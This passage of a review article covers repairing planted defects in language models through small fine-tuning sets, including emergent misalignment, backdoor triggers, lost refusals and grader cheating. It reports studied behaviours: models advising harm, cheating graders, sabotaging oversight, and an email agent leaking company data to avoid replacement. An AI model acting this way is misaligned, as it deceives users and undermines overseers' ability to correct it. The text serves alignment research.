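# Repairing trained-in model behaviours with small fine-tuning sets: how much data it takes, whether the data must match the defect, and what a successful repair proves

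## Trained-in defects, repair by fine-tuning, and how both are measured

Training can give a language model unwanted behaviours, or defects, such as giving dangerous advice or misbehaving whenever a certain word appears in a prompt. Developers can often stop such a behaviour by training the model a little further on good examples, called the repair set. In studies from 2025 and 2026, this set usually contains between a few dozen and a few thousand examples.

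*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) describes a typical case. Epifano trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice mixed with an equal number of ordinary chat exchanges. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions as well. A second model rated 28.5% of its coherent answers to 56 open-ended questions as misaligned, compared with 0.64% for the original model. A short further round of training on 1,712 correct medical answers cut the rate to 2.4%.

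The bad answers in such datasets tend to be fluent and friendly. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user who has taken the antidepressant sertraline for nine months and feels well asks whether it is okay to just stop. The bad answer congratulates the user and tells them to stop if they feel ready. The good answer warns of discontinuation symptoms and relapse, and tells them to plan a gradual reduction with the prescribing doctor.

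### Supervised fine-tuning

The damage and the repair in Epifano's experiment came from the same procedure, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training of a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For each training example, the software feeds in the prompt followed by the target answer and reads off the probability that the model gave to each token of that answer. It then computes a loss, a number that is large when those probabilities are low. With x for the prompt and y for the answer, as Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write them, the loss on one example is

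L = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Most of the pressure to change therefore comes from the places where the target answer surprises the model.

The loss excludes the prompt's tokens. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the code measures the prompt's length in tokens and gives every position in it a label that the loss ignores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model should learn to produce responses and does not need to predict what users will type. This affects how one counts data. Epifano's 1,712 corrections came to about 241,000 tokens, but only about 116,000 of them, or 68 per answer, contributed to the loss.

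One optimizer step works on a batch of examples. The software averages the loss over the batch, calculates how a small change in each trainable weight would alter that average, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the move; Epifano used 2 × 10⁻⁵. If a batch doesn't fit in memory, the software processes it in portions and adds up the results before moving any weights. *Safety Mid-Training* lists 4 examples per device, 4 accumulated portions and an effective batch size of 64, which implies four devices. Converting between steps and examples requires the effective batch size.

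An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, so the number of steps is the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size and rounded up. Epifano's repair took 107 steps for one epoch of 1,712 examples at batch size 16. The damaging run took 857 steps for one epoch of 13,698 examples at the same batch size.

Papers report the size of a repair in both steps and samples, and the two figures sometimes disagree. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair of OpenAI's GPT-4o that took 35 steps at batch size four, and gives this as 120 samples, although 35 times 4 is 140. OpenAI's own summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives 30 steps and 120 examples, which is consistent with a batch size of four.

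The units also matter when two training sets differ in size, because an experimenter can match the steps or the epochs but not both. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad rows and kept the run at 857 steps, the model saw each remaining example about 1.14 times.

Two runs on the same data will differ because training involves chance. A random seed fixes the chance elements, which in Epifano's runs were the starting values of the trainable weights and the order of the examples. The 28.5% above is the mean of three seeds, which gave 28.2, 29.6 and 27.6%. Epifano also compared treatments seed by seed, matching seed 1 of one with seed 1 of another, so that chance effects common to both runs cancel out. Several comparisons in the paper were still unresolved because there were only three seeds.

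Many of these experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains only a small addition to the model. It keeps an original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W₀ + BA. The pair is called an adapter, and its rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, a rank-1 adapter has 2,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. B starts at zero, so the adapter initially has no effect. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000.

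Epifano trained a rank-1 adapter on bad medical advice, attaching it to a single matrix in one layer, and the repair continued to train that same adapter. Because the original weights W₀ never changed, deleting the adapter would have undone the damage completely. The experiments don't use this option because it isn't available to a developer whose model picked up a defect along with months of useful training.

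Which weights the adapter modifies can matter too. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on thirteen harmful datasets, and one, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed. Their adapters reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers, because the other 48 use a different mechanism, and the paper suggests this as a possible cause. If a model resists a defect under LoRA, the adapter may have reached too few of its weights.

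### The defects, and why researchers plant them

Epifano's model shows emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect in February 2025, and restated and extended the finding in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out requests. Its output also included claims that AI should enslave humans, and violent or illegal advice in response to harmless questions. On a selected set of such questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o.

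In Betley and colleagues' control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for a class on security. Since only the apparent purpose of the insecure code had changed, they propose that the intent implied by the assistant's answers drives the effect. Others have since produced the same effect by training models on bad medical, financial and sports advice.

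Exploitation of hints or graders is a narrower defect, and standard misalignment questions can miss it almost entirely. A model with this defect copies an answer leaked in the prompt, or writes whatever the scoring rule rewards, instead of doing the task. Epifano trained a version of the Qwen model on 605 demonstrations of such cheating, mixed with harmless data. A judge scored its cheating on 150 unseen tasks at 63.5 out of 100, compared with 20.9 for the original model. But the misalignment rate on the 56 open questions was only 0.8 to 1.4% in every version trained. Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, even though it deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often.

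A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a specific word. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make emergent misalignment depend on such a trigger. Testing such a model without the trigger gives little evidence of whether it has the defect, either before or after a repair.

In nearly all of this work, the researchers train the defect into the model themselves. A model deliberately given a known defect is called a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice of biology. This helps the study of repair because the experimenter has the clean model for comparison, knows which training examples did the harm, and can vary one thing at a time. The experimenter can also check whether a diagnosis is correct. Epifano tried several statistical methods for finding the training rows responsible for the misaligned answers. On the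 groups of rows used to develop it, the best method correlated at 0.87 with the measured effect of deleting those rows, but on twenty new groups the correlation was −0.05. That second check meant retraining the model without each group in turn, which requires the training data and the resources to repeat the run. Because the bad rows were labelled, Epifano could also see that 159 of the 685 rows the locating method ranked highest were harmless.

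Askin and colleagues built an artificial language with its own grammar and trained a small model on it from scratch. The "aligned" and "misaligned" answers are both valid responses to the same input, such as the last item of a sequence and the first. The "misaligned" answer isn't harmful, but the experimenters control how similar any two topics or tasks are, and everything the model saw beforehand.

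The drawback of model organisms is that they are less realistic. Wang and colleagues concede that theirs was an easy case, since they already knew the bad behaviour, could elicit it with a ready-made set of prompts, and were comparing models separated by only a brief round of training. When they fine-tuned on text written by people instead of synthetic bad advice, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the starting model was already slightly misaligned. A repair tested on a model organism is tested on a recent, strong and fairly uniform defect, and defects that grow slowly over long training could behave differently.

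### The misalignment rate

The usual measure of emergent misalignment goes back to the original experiment. The researcher puts a fixed set of open-ended questions to the model, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and draws many answers to each with some randomness switched on. A judge, itself a language model, gives every answer two scores from 0 to 100, for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence above 50. The misalignment rate is then

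(answers with alignment < 30 and coherence > 50) ÷ (answers with coherence > 50)

The coherence condition excludes gibberish, which a damaged model may produce a lot of and a judge could wrongly score as malicious. Epifano drew 20 answers to each of the 56 questions, or 1,120 per trained model.

Papers differ on the denominator. Epifano divides by the coherent answers, as in the formula. Askin and colleagues leave out refusals and divide by all other answers that the judge could score, coherent or not. Domingues and colleagues divide by the coherent answers, but whether they count refusals depends on the behaviour being measured. They keep refusals to give dangerous instructions, because those are good answers, and drop refusals to answer factual questions, because those contain nothing to check.

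The misalignment rate over all attempted answers is often only slightly lower than the rate over coherent answers. In Epifano's data the gap was never more than 2.4 percentage points. The gap grows as coherence falls. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, drew 150 answers to each of eight questions from one fine-tuned model. Of these, 918 were coherent, and 54 of the coherent answers were misaligned, which is 5.9% of the coherent answers and 4.5% of all 1,200.

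The same model's training data contained no bad advice, only unpopular aesthetic preferences. Harmless but odd training can evidently produce a rate of a few per cent, so a small rate that remains after a repair is hard to interpret without a comparison model.

The choice of judge affects the measured misalignment rate more than the choice of denominator does. Gupta and colleagues re-scored one fixed collection of answers under different judges and threshold rules, including whether a score exactly on the threshold counts, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Some judges agree more closely. Epifano's main judge and GPT-4o gave alignment scores that correlated at 0.95, and the judge used by Askin and colleagues matched a human annotator on 88% to 96% of answers, depending on the task. Comparing a model before and after repair is therefore reasonably safe within a paper that uses a single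 judge, but comparing rates across papers is not. Wang and colleagues, for instance, use 44 questions and a stricter definition of misalignment that excludes wanting more power, and they draw a new answer whenever one is incoherent, so their figure of nearly zero after repair is not directly comparable with Epifano's 2.4%.

A single rate also hides what kind of harm lies behind it. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, among them deception, discrimination and flattery of the user, on 3,202 test items. They express each change as a share of the room that was left for the behaviour to get worse:

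Δ = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

Across 104 fine-tuned models, the conventional rate on eight questions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average of these changes, but it was a poor guide to individual behaviours. In 68% of the pairs of models with identical conventional rates, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Averaged over the eight base models, training on insecure code gave a conventional rate of 0.00 but raised discrimination by 0.18 on this scale. A repair that brings the conventional rate to zero could therefore leave a change of that size in place.

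Ordinary ability tests can miss trained-in defects. Epifano gave the damaged models medical multiple-choice exams, and every pooled score was within one point of the original model's. But a judge scored their free-form medical answers at 36 to 40 out of 100, compared with 93 for the original model's.

### What the repair data can share with the defect

Anyone assembling a repair set has to decide how closely it should resemble the data that caused the defect. "Matched data" is too vague a term, because data can match in several respects. Askin and colleagues distinguish two of these, domain and task. The domain is the prompt's subject area (medicine, finance or sport). The task is what the model has to do (give advice, explain a concept, assess a text or summarise a passage). The researchers wrote good and bad answers to the same prompts for every combination of the three domains and four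 tasks.

The sertraline question shows what each kind of match would mean in practice.

| What the repair data share with the bad data | Example for a model trained on bad medical advice |
|---|---|
| The same prompts | The sertraline question itself, now with the correct answer |
| The same subject area | A sound explanation of how antidepressants work |
| The same task | Sound advice on whether to put all one's savings into one company |
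| The same trigger (backdoors only) | Good answers to prompts that contain the trigger word |
| Nothing | Ordinary chat, chosen without regard to the defect |

The rows overlap because repair data that reuses the same prompts also shares their subject area and task. New questions from patients seeking advice share both with the bad data, even though they repeat no prompt. A trigger can appear in a prompt on any subject. When a paper reports that "in-domain" data repaired a model, it helps to check which of these properties the paper held constant.

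Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task as the bad data than to prompts on the same subject. A model trained on bad medical advice is therefore more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a bad medical summary. This does not show that the effects of a repair must also depend more on task than on subject.

### Diagnosis-based repair

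All the choices in the table except the last presuppose some knowledge of what went wrong. A diagnosis-based repair sets out to obtain that knowledge first, and then builds the fix from it. In outline the steps are these:

1. Define the unwanted behaviour so that it can be counted, with prompts that bring it out and a rule for scoring the answers.
2. Propose a cause. This may be a group of training examples, a cue in the prompt, or something inside the model.
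3. Intervene on the proposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.
4. Build the repair from the finding, for instance by correcting the examples identified in step 2.
5. Measure the behaviour again.

Wang and colleagues carried out the first three steps in unusual detail. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many components, most of them inactive at any moment. Each component corresponds to a direction in activation space. They picked the 1,000 components, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after training on bad data, and tested each by adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o. Ten of them produced misaligned answers most strongly. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Subtracting its direction from the damaged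 models' activations made them less misaligned, which is good evidence that it helps cause the misalignment.

They fine-tuned the model that had learned insecure code on secure code and, in a separate run, on correct health advice. The misalignment almost disappeared in both runs. Choosing either dataset did not require knowing about the toxic persona, and choosing the health advice did not even require knowing that insecure code had caused the misalignment.

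This creates a problem for anyone who offers a successful repair as proof of a diagnosis. Suppose an investigator concludes that a certain group of examples caused a defect, trains the model on corrected versions of them, and the defect goes away. How strongly this supports the diagnosis depends on how likely the repair would have been to succeed if the diagnosis were wrong. As an illustration, if such a repair works 95% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 20% of the time after a mistaken one, success multiplies the odds that the diagnosis is correct by nearly five. If it works 90% of the time after a mistaken one, the odds rise by about 6%, and the investigator has learned almost nothing about the cause. This holds whether the repair removed the learned tendency or only suppressed it.

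Gupta and colleagues make a related distinction between claims about behaviour and claims about causes. A fall in the misalignment rate is enough to support the claim that the model now behaves better on the questions asked. To support the claim that a particular set of examples or an internal component was responsible, researchers need an intervention whose effect the alternative explanations do not also predict. For repair by fine-tuning, the obvious alternative is that almost any good data would have worked. How plausible that is depends on how much data repairs need and how closely the data must resemble the defect.

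## How many examples a repair takes

The best-known repair of emergent misalignment took about 140 examples. Wang and colleagues had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They repaired it with either secure code, which shared the subject and task of the bad data, or correct health advice, which shared neither. After 35 steps of four examples each, the misalignment rate fell from above 10% to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. They attributed the 0.1% that remained with secure code to a single ambiguous answer.

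Later papers quote this result as 35 steps, 120 samples or "a few hundred" samples, but all these figures come from one experiment. The figure of 120 fits step 30, by which point the model repaired with secure code had already reached 0%, according to OpenAI. Wang and colleagues also state the result less precisely, as 200 samples in an overview of their results and "a few hundred" in their abstract.

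The larger figures are safer for planning, because the figure of 140 examples comes from a single test. On a wider set of 179 prompts, every kind of misbehaviour declined during the repair, but some kinds had still not returned to normal after 180 steps, or 720 examples. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. A developer who cares about other behaviours may therefore need several times 140 examples.

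The size of the repair relative to the original damage also depends on whether it is measured in examples or steps. Wang and colleagues' standard batch size for the damaging runs was 64, so 6,000 examples took about 94 steps. The damage took 43 times as many examples as the repair, but less than three times as many steps.

### Forty examples, and the length of the answers

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe a repair that seemed to need only 40 examples. They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one that GPT-4o had written. They trained the model in three phases, on risky, safe and then risky answers or on safe, risky and then safe answers, with a rank-1 adapter and again with a rank-32 adapter on all the target modules. At each measurement, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions, had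 GPT-4o mini score them for alignment and coherence, and applied the usual thresholds.

The first risky phase raised the misalignment rate sharply, and the safe phase brought it down within 40 examples. The rate then stayed low through the second risky phase, which was more surprising because the same risky advice had easily misaligned the original model.

The repair may have taken fewer than 40 examples. Rao and colleagues saved a checkpoint every fifth step, so 40 examples was the earliest point at which they could have seen it. They equate step 5 with 40 examples, which implies eight per step, although they state a batch size of two. Their phases lasted about 700 steps for 6,000 examples, which also implies roughly eight, so they probably accumulated four batches of two before each update.

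Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. They made each safe answer about as long as its risky counterpart and ran the phases again. This time the second risky phase misaligned the repaired model. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

When they controlled for length, the protection against renewed misalignment disappeared, but the repair still worked. Their caption for the equal-length runs reports realignment, and in their discussion they describe repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. These results don't support the conclusion in their abstract that rapid realignment "largely" disappears once length is controlled. They don't report how many examples the repair needed with equal lengths, so we can't tell from this paper whether it became slower. They also leave out the answer lengths and the number of seeds.

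It is unclear why longer answers would protect a model. They put more tokens into the loss, so the safe phase may simply have given the model more training. The model could also have learned to use length as a cue, giving safe long answers and risky short ones. It would then look safe on open-ended questions if it usually answers those at length. Rao and colleagues did not test either explanation.

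Rao and colleagues tested whether the adapter's weights show when a model switches from one behaviour to the other. Earlier work with similar models had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction the weights were moving. They found such a turn near step 200 of the first risky phase, but misalignment did not rise with it, and the later phases had many smaller turns instead. A developer still has to sample answers to find out when a repair is complete.

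### Lost refusals need even less

The idea that a small set of good examples can align a model dates from 2023. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, and proposed that alignment mainly teaches a model which style and format to use. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi and colleagues mixed a few hundred safety examples into ordinary fine-tuning data. This made the models much safer, though too many safety examples made them refuse harmless requests. Both groups started from models without any alignment training. Later researchers found that even fewer examples can restore good behaviour after it has been damaged.

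Most of these studies look at models that stop refusing harmful requests after further fine-tuning, which is a different defect from emergent misalignment. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra refusal training on 256 examples, which brought this rate to 0%. Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, then raised it to 85.7%. Ten safety examples brought it back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

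The damage from 5,000 examples apparently took more examples to repair, even though the attack success rate just before that repair was lower, at 74.8%. The severity of a defect on a test is therefore a poor guide to how many examples its repair needs. But while 10 and 50 examples were enough, fewer might have worked as well.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, repaired models with a single example, a short refusal to explain how to bypass system security checks. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, which raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 95.5%. Ten epochs of training on the one refusal lowered it to 0%. The same treatment brought the rates for Mistral and Qwen models slightly below their original levels of 23.6% and 12.1%, respectively. One example was enough whether the harmful training set had 100, 500 or 1,000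 pairs.

The repair trained on only one example, but it also needed ten optimizer steps, one per epoch, and a way to select the example. Zhang and colleagues chose it from 256 candidates with an optimization procedure that compared the repaired model with the original model on harmful prompts, and with the fine-tuned model on the user's task. A developer would need the candidates, the original model and both kinds of prompt to repeat this selection.

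How well the repair worked depended on which refusal was used as the example. Before repair, attacks on a damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 95.2% of the time. Two of three general refusals reduced that rate to 0%, and the third reduced it to 0.3%. A refusal about malware reduced it only to 16.4%, and one about personal financial advice to 15.2%. Adding more examples did little for safety and noticeably lowered the model's score on the task it had been fine-tuned for.

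| Defect | Data that caused it | Repair that sufficed on the main test |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, GPT-4o (Wang and colleagues) | 6,000 insecure code answers | 120 to 140 secure code answers |
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen2.5-14B (Rao and colleagues) | 6,000 risky financial answers | 40 or fewer safe financial answers, longer than the risky ones |
| Lost refusals, Llama 3.1 8B (Guo and colleagues) | 100 ordinary answers | 10 safety examples |
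| Lost refusals, Llama 3.1 8B (Guo and colleagues) | 5,000 ordinary answers | 50 safety examples |
| Lost refusals, Llama 3.1 8B (Zhang and colleagues) | 100 harmful answers | 1 selected refusal, seen ten times |

Repairing other defects may take more examples than restoring refusals does. Guo and colleagues restored many refusals without any training by making each answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". In the model that had learned from 256 refusals, this cut the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9%, so the model evidently still had most of what it needed to refuse. A defect that has replaced a skill, or that depends on an unknown cue, could need far more data. In one later experiment, a hidden defect remained after training on 10,000 benign examples.

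### How to find the dose

Since the number of examples needed varies this much across published repairs, a developer has to measure it for the defect at hand. The developer first sets a target, such as a misalignment rate no more than one percentage point above the clean model's. The developer then trains on repair sets of increasing size, such as 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 examples, starting each time from the same damaged checkpoint.

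These sets should be nested, so that the 30 examples include the 10 and the 100 include the 30. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) nests its document sets this way, with each smaller set forming the beginning of the next larger one. If the sets were separate random draws, a small set could beat a larger one because it happened to contain a very effective example, like Zhang and colleagues' general refusals. With nested sets, the larger set differs from the smaller one only by the added examples, so the experimenter can see what they contribute.

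Every set in a nested series contains the same first ten examples, so an unusually good or bad first ten affects all the results. The remedy is to shuffle the whole pool several times and build a new nested series from each shuffle, each with its own training seed. Five sizes and three shuffles make 15 short runs. If the repair takes 30 examples in one series and 300 in another, the result to report is that range, which a single series would not have shown.

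Saving frequent checkpoints during one long run takes less compute than doing a separate run for each dataset size, and it shows roughly which sizes to examine. It doesn't fully replace separate runs, because the learning rate usually changes over a run. In Baines and colleagues' fine-tuning, it rose over the first 5% of 512 steps, or about 26 steps, and then slowly fell. At their batch size of 32, a checkpoint after 160 examples comes at step 5, when the learning rate has reached only a fifth of its peak. A complete run on the same 160 examples would have gone through the whole rise and fall, so the two models would have been trained differently on the same data.

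An experiment needs many sampled answers to detect a low remaining rate of misalignment. If none of 400 answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence and assuming the answers are independent. Wang and colleagues report rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, and telling these apart takes at least 1,500 answers from each model.

### Counting answer tokens

Rao and colleagues' experience shows why equal numbers of examples don't guarantee equal training. Only the answer contributes to the loss, and answers differ greatly in length. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned on demonstrations of 300 to 1,200 tokens, but the answer made up only about 2% of each, or 6 to 24 tokens. A thousand of these demonstrations therefore contain 6,000 to 24,000 answer tokens. A thousand of Epifano's medical corrections, at 68 answer tokens each, contain 68,000, even though the corrections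 are shorter overall.

Answer tokens are still an imperfect measure, because a token the model already expects teaches it little. This made-up example compares two repair sets of 100 examples, using a loss of −log P per token.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 100 | 100 |
| Tokens per answer | 60 | 240 |
| Total answer tokens | 6,000 | 24,000 |
| Probability the model gives each target token | 0.5 | 0.9 |
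| Loss per token | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Total loss | about 4,200 | about 2,500 |

Set B has four times as many answer tokens, but set A has the higher total loss at the start. An experimenter can compute this total in minutes by running the damaged model over both sets without training it. A severalfold difference between the sets suggests that the comparison is uneven, but the total loss does not predict whether a repair will succeed, because unfamiliar spelling or layout can also raise it.

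How much each answer counts also depends on how the software averages the loss. Suppose a batch has answers of 50, 50, 50 and 450 tokens. If the software averages over all answer tokens in the batch, the long answer gets 75% of the weight. If it averages within each answer first, every answer gets 25%. Making all the answers longer doesn't automatically make the steps bigger under either method, but each step then rests on more text, so its direction depends less on chance. Baines and colleagues turned off packing, which joins several short examples into one long sequence, because it changes which examples the model trains on together.

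The cleanest way to compare two kinds of repair data is to give them answers of similar length, as Rao and colleagues eventually did. If matching the lengths would spoil the answers, the experimenter can run the comparison twice, once with equal numbers of examples and once with equal numbers of answer tokens, and trust a difference that appears both times. In one experiment, Baines and colleagues kept the prompts, the number of examples and the training procedure fixed and replaced only a given share of the answers. This design suits questions about the mixture of good and bad data, because the number of training steps stays the same whatever share is replaced.

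### What makes an example count for more

Baines and colleagues' main experiment helps explain how a few examples can have a large effect. They studied midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model reads documents chosen to shape its behaviour. The models' task was to assign crews to trading ships. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter with fairness rules, and others read about dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. All the models then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest.

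A model that had read 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time on new cases where the charter did not favour the cheapest crew. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that chose the cheapest crew against the charter, that rate fell to 13%. In the other direction, 164 examples that favoured the charter cut choices of the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. They give the length of the 164 examples as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another. Only the answers, about 2% of the text, entered the loss, which is roughly 900 to 1,600 tokens per pass.

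The other 8,028 examples did not counter this effect, because they fitted both motives equally well. An example is more effective the more its answer differs from the one the unwanted tendency would have produced. This suggests building a repair set by first running the damaged model on the candidate prompts and favouring those it gets wrong. A prompt the model already answers well can preserve good behaviour but does little to correct the defect. Most of these runs used one seed, so the exact percentages could shift.

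Training a model on documents beforehand can also make later examples more effective. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on synthetic documents discussing a Model Spec, a developer's account of how a model should behave and why. They then fine-tuned the models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour. In their test, a model working as a company's email agent finds out that it may be replaced and can prevent this by, for example, leaking company data. Nobody had deliberately trained the models to misbehave this way, but Qwen2.5-32B did so 68% of the time and Qwen3-32B 54%. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning reduced these rates to 5% and 7%. Fine-tuning alone, on answers that included written reasoning, reduced them to 48% and 14%.

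Li and colleagues then varied the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. After 41 million tokens of midtraining, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times less fine-tuning data for similar results. Qwen3-32B needed 60 times less when the answers contained no reasoning and 10 times less when they did. The factor of 60 is almost the largest this range allows, since 80,000 is 64 times 1,250, so it must depend on the extreme ends of the curves, and each curve comes from one training seed. With large fine-tuning sets on Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with reasoning caught up, and both methods came close to zero.

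The reduction in fine-tuning examples also doesn't account for the midtraining documents. If a fine-tuning example averages 500 tokens, 80,000 examples contain 40 million tokens, about as many as the midtraining used. The method reduces the number of demonstrations needed, which may take a lot of work to write and check, but it may not reduce the total amount of training.

Other results make the size of the benefit less certain. Baines and colleagues tested the released Qwen2.5-32B models and confirmed the main effect, finding 3.3% misalignment with midtraining and 47.9% without. But when they trained their own versions and inverted 2% of the fine-tuning answers, the midtrained model's misalignment rose from 6% to 31%. With 20% of answers inverted, it reached 67%, the same as the model without midtraining. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects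 of midtraining on misaligned documents tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason.

There is also the question of whether midtraining really makes the fine-tuning examples more efficient, or just adds an effect of its own. Baines and colleagues checked this on six models with a simpler task, in which the models learned preferences about cheese that could reflect a taste for affordable things or for American ones. If T is the strength of the intended trait, efficiency requires that

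T(both) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(midtraining only) + T(neither) > 0

The condition is that fine-tuning must add more to a midtrained model than to an ordinary one. Of twelve comparisons, six clearly met it, one met it marginally and five did not. Anyone who believes that a particular kind of preparation makes repair data more efficient can test this by running the same four versions.

The content of the documents also mattered. Li and colleagues compared a spec that listed only rules with one that also explained the reasons for them. On Qwen2.5-32B, the explanations cut the share of cases in which the model twisted its own safety rules to justify a harmful act from 20% to 2%. A spec of the same length that gave more detailed rules instead of explanations brought it to 12%. All the specs used the same amount of training text, so the amount does not explain the difference. Li and colleagues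 did not test whether explanations would also reduce the number of examples needed to repair a planted defect.

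## Does the repair data have to match the defect?

Emergently misaligned models can usually recover with repair data that has little in common with the data that damaged them. Wang and colleagues repaired a model damaged by insecure code almost as well with health advice as with secure code, but that was a single comparison. Later experiments systematically varied how closely the repair data matched the damaging data, and in most of them good answers on another subject or for another task brought the misalignment rate close to zero. Closer data can still work better. When Epifano trained on each kind of data for the same short run, ordinary chat removed about half of the misalignment and correct medical answers removed nearly all of it. It made almost no difference whether those medical answers used the same prompts as the bad ones.

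### Twelve defects and twelve repair sets

The largest test is in *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), the current version of the paper with the sertraline example. It uses twelve datasets of 4,100 training prompts each, one for each combination of the three subjects and four tasks.

Askin and colleagues trained a model on the bad answers from one of twelve datasets and merged the adapter into its weights. They then trained a fresh adapter on the good answers from the same dataset or one of the others. They tried every pairing on three starting models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, for 144 repairs per model and 432 in total. In half of the pairings, the repair data shared neither the subject nor the task of the bad data.

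| What the repair set shares with the bad data | Pairings per model |
|---|---|
| The same prompts, and so the same subject and task | 12 |
| The task but not the subject | 24 |
| The subject but not the task | 36 |
| Neither | 72 |

Askin and colleagues tested each repaired model on 240 prompts covering 29 subjects, with four answers to each prompt. Most repair sets brought Qwen's misalignment rate to near zero, regardless of how they were related to the bad data. The rate was also low after most repairs of Llama and Olmo. Some repairs of each model may have worked less well, but the researchers describe the results as nearly uniform, both in the averages by task and in the individual pairings.

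The damage had been much less uniform. On held-out prompts from all twelve datasets, Olmo models trained on bad explanations gave misaligned answers 62.7% of the time, and those trained on bad summaries 24.2%. The subject hardly mattered, with averages between 45.5% and 47.9%. For Llama the averages by task ran from 22.7% to 69.4%. (These prompts differ from the 240 used after repair, so subtracting one rate from the other would not give the size of the improvement.)

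The artificial language separates task from domain more sharply. Askin and colleagues taught a small model the "misaligned" answer for one task in one domain, using ten training steps of 16 examples each. The share of such answers on that task rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains, including one that had almost nothing in common with the training domain. It barely rose on one of the other tasks.

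The grid of repairs makes it unlikely that repairs of this size spread in the same way. If they did, fine-tuning on good summaries would do little for a model that had learned to give bad advice.

The grid shows that unmatched data can repair a model, but not whether it works as quickly as matched data, because every repair set was large. Each repair used 4,100 examples and 257 steps, the same amount of training as the damage and about 30 times the 140 examples that Wang and colleagues needed. If matched data repaired a model in 100 examples and unmatched data took 1,000, both would still show a rate near zero after 4,100. Every run also used the same random seed.

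The twelve repair sets are also more alike than their labels suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all the good answers under instructions to be cautious, stick to the evidence and refer people to professionals where appropriate. All the prompts came from areas where a careless answer could do harm, and none of the sets consists of ordinary chat. A model repaired with careful financial summaries is therefore still trained on careful answers about risk, even if it learned its bad behaviour from medical advice.

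### Repairing a model with the text that damaged it

Askin and colleagues ran another set of repairs that separates the text of the training data from the behaviour it teaches. They used distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to match the next-token probabilities of another, the teacher. The student was the damaged model and the teacher was the original, undamaged one. In the same notation as the SFT loss, the loss on one example is

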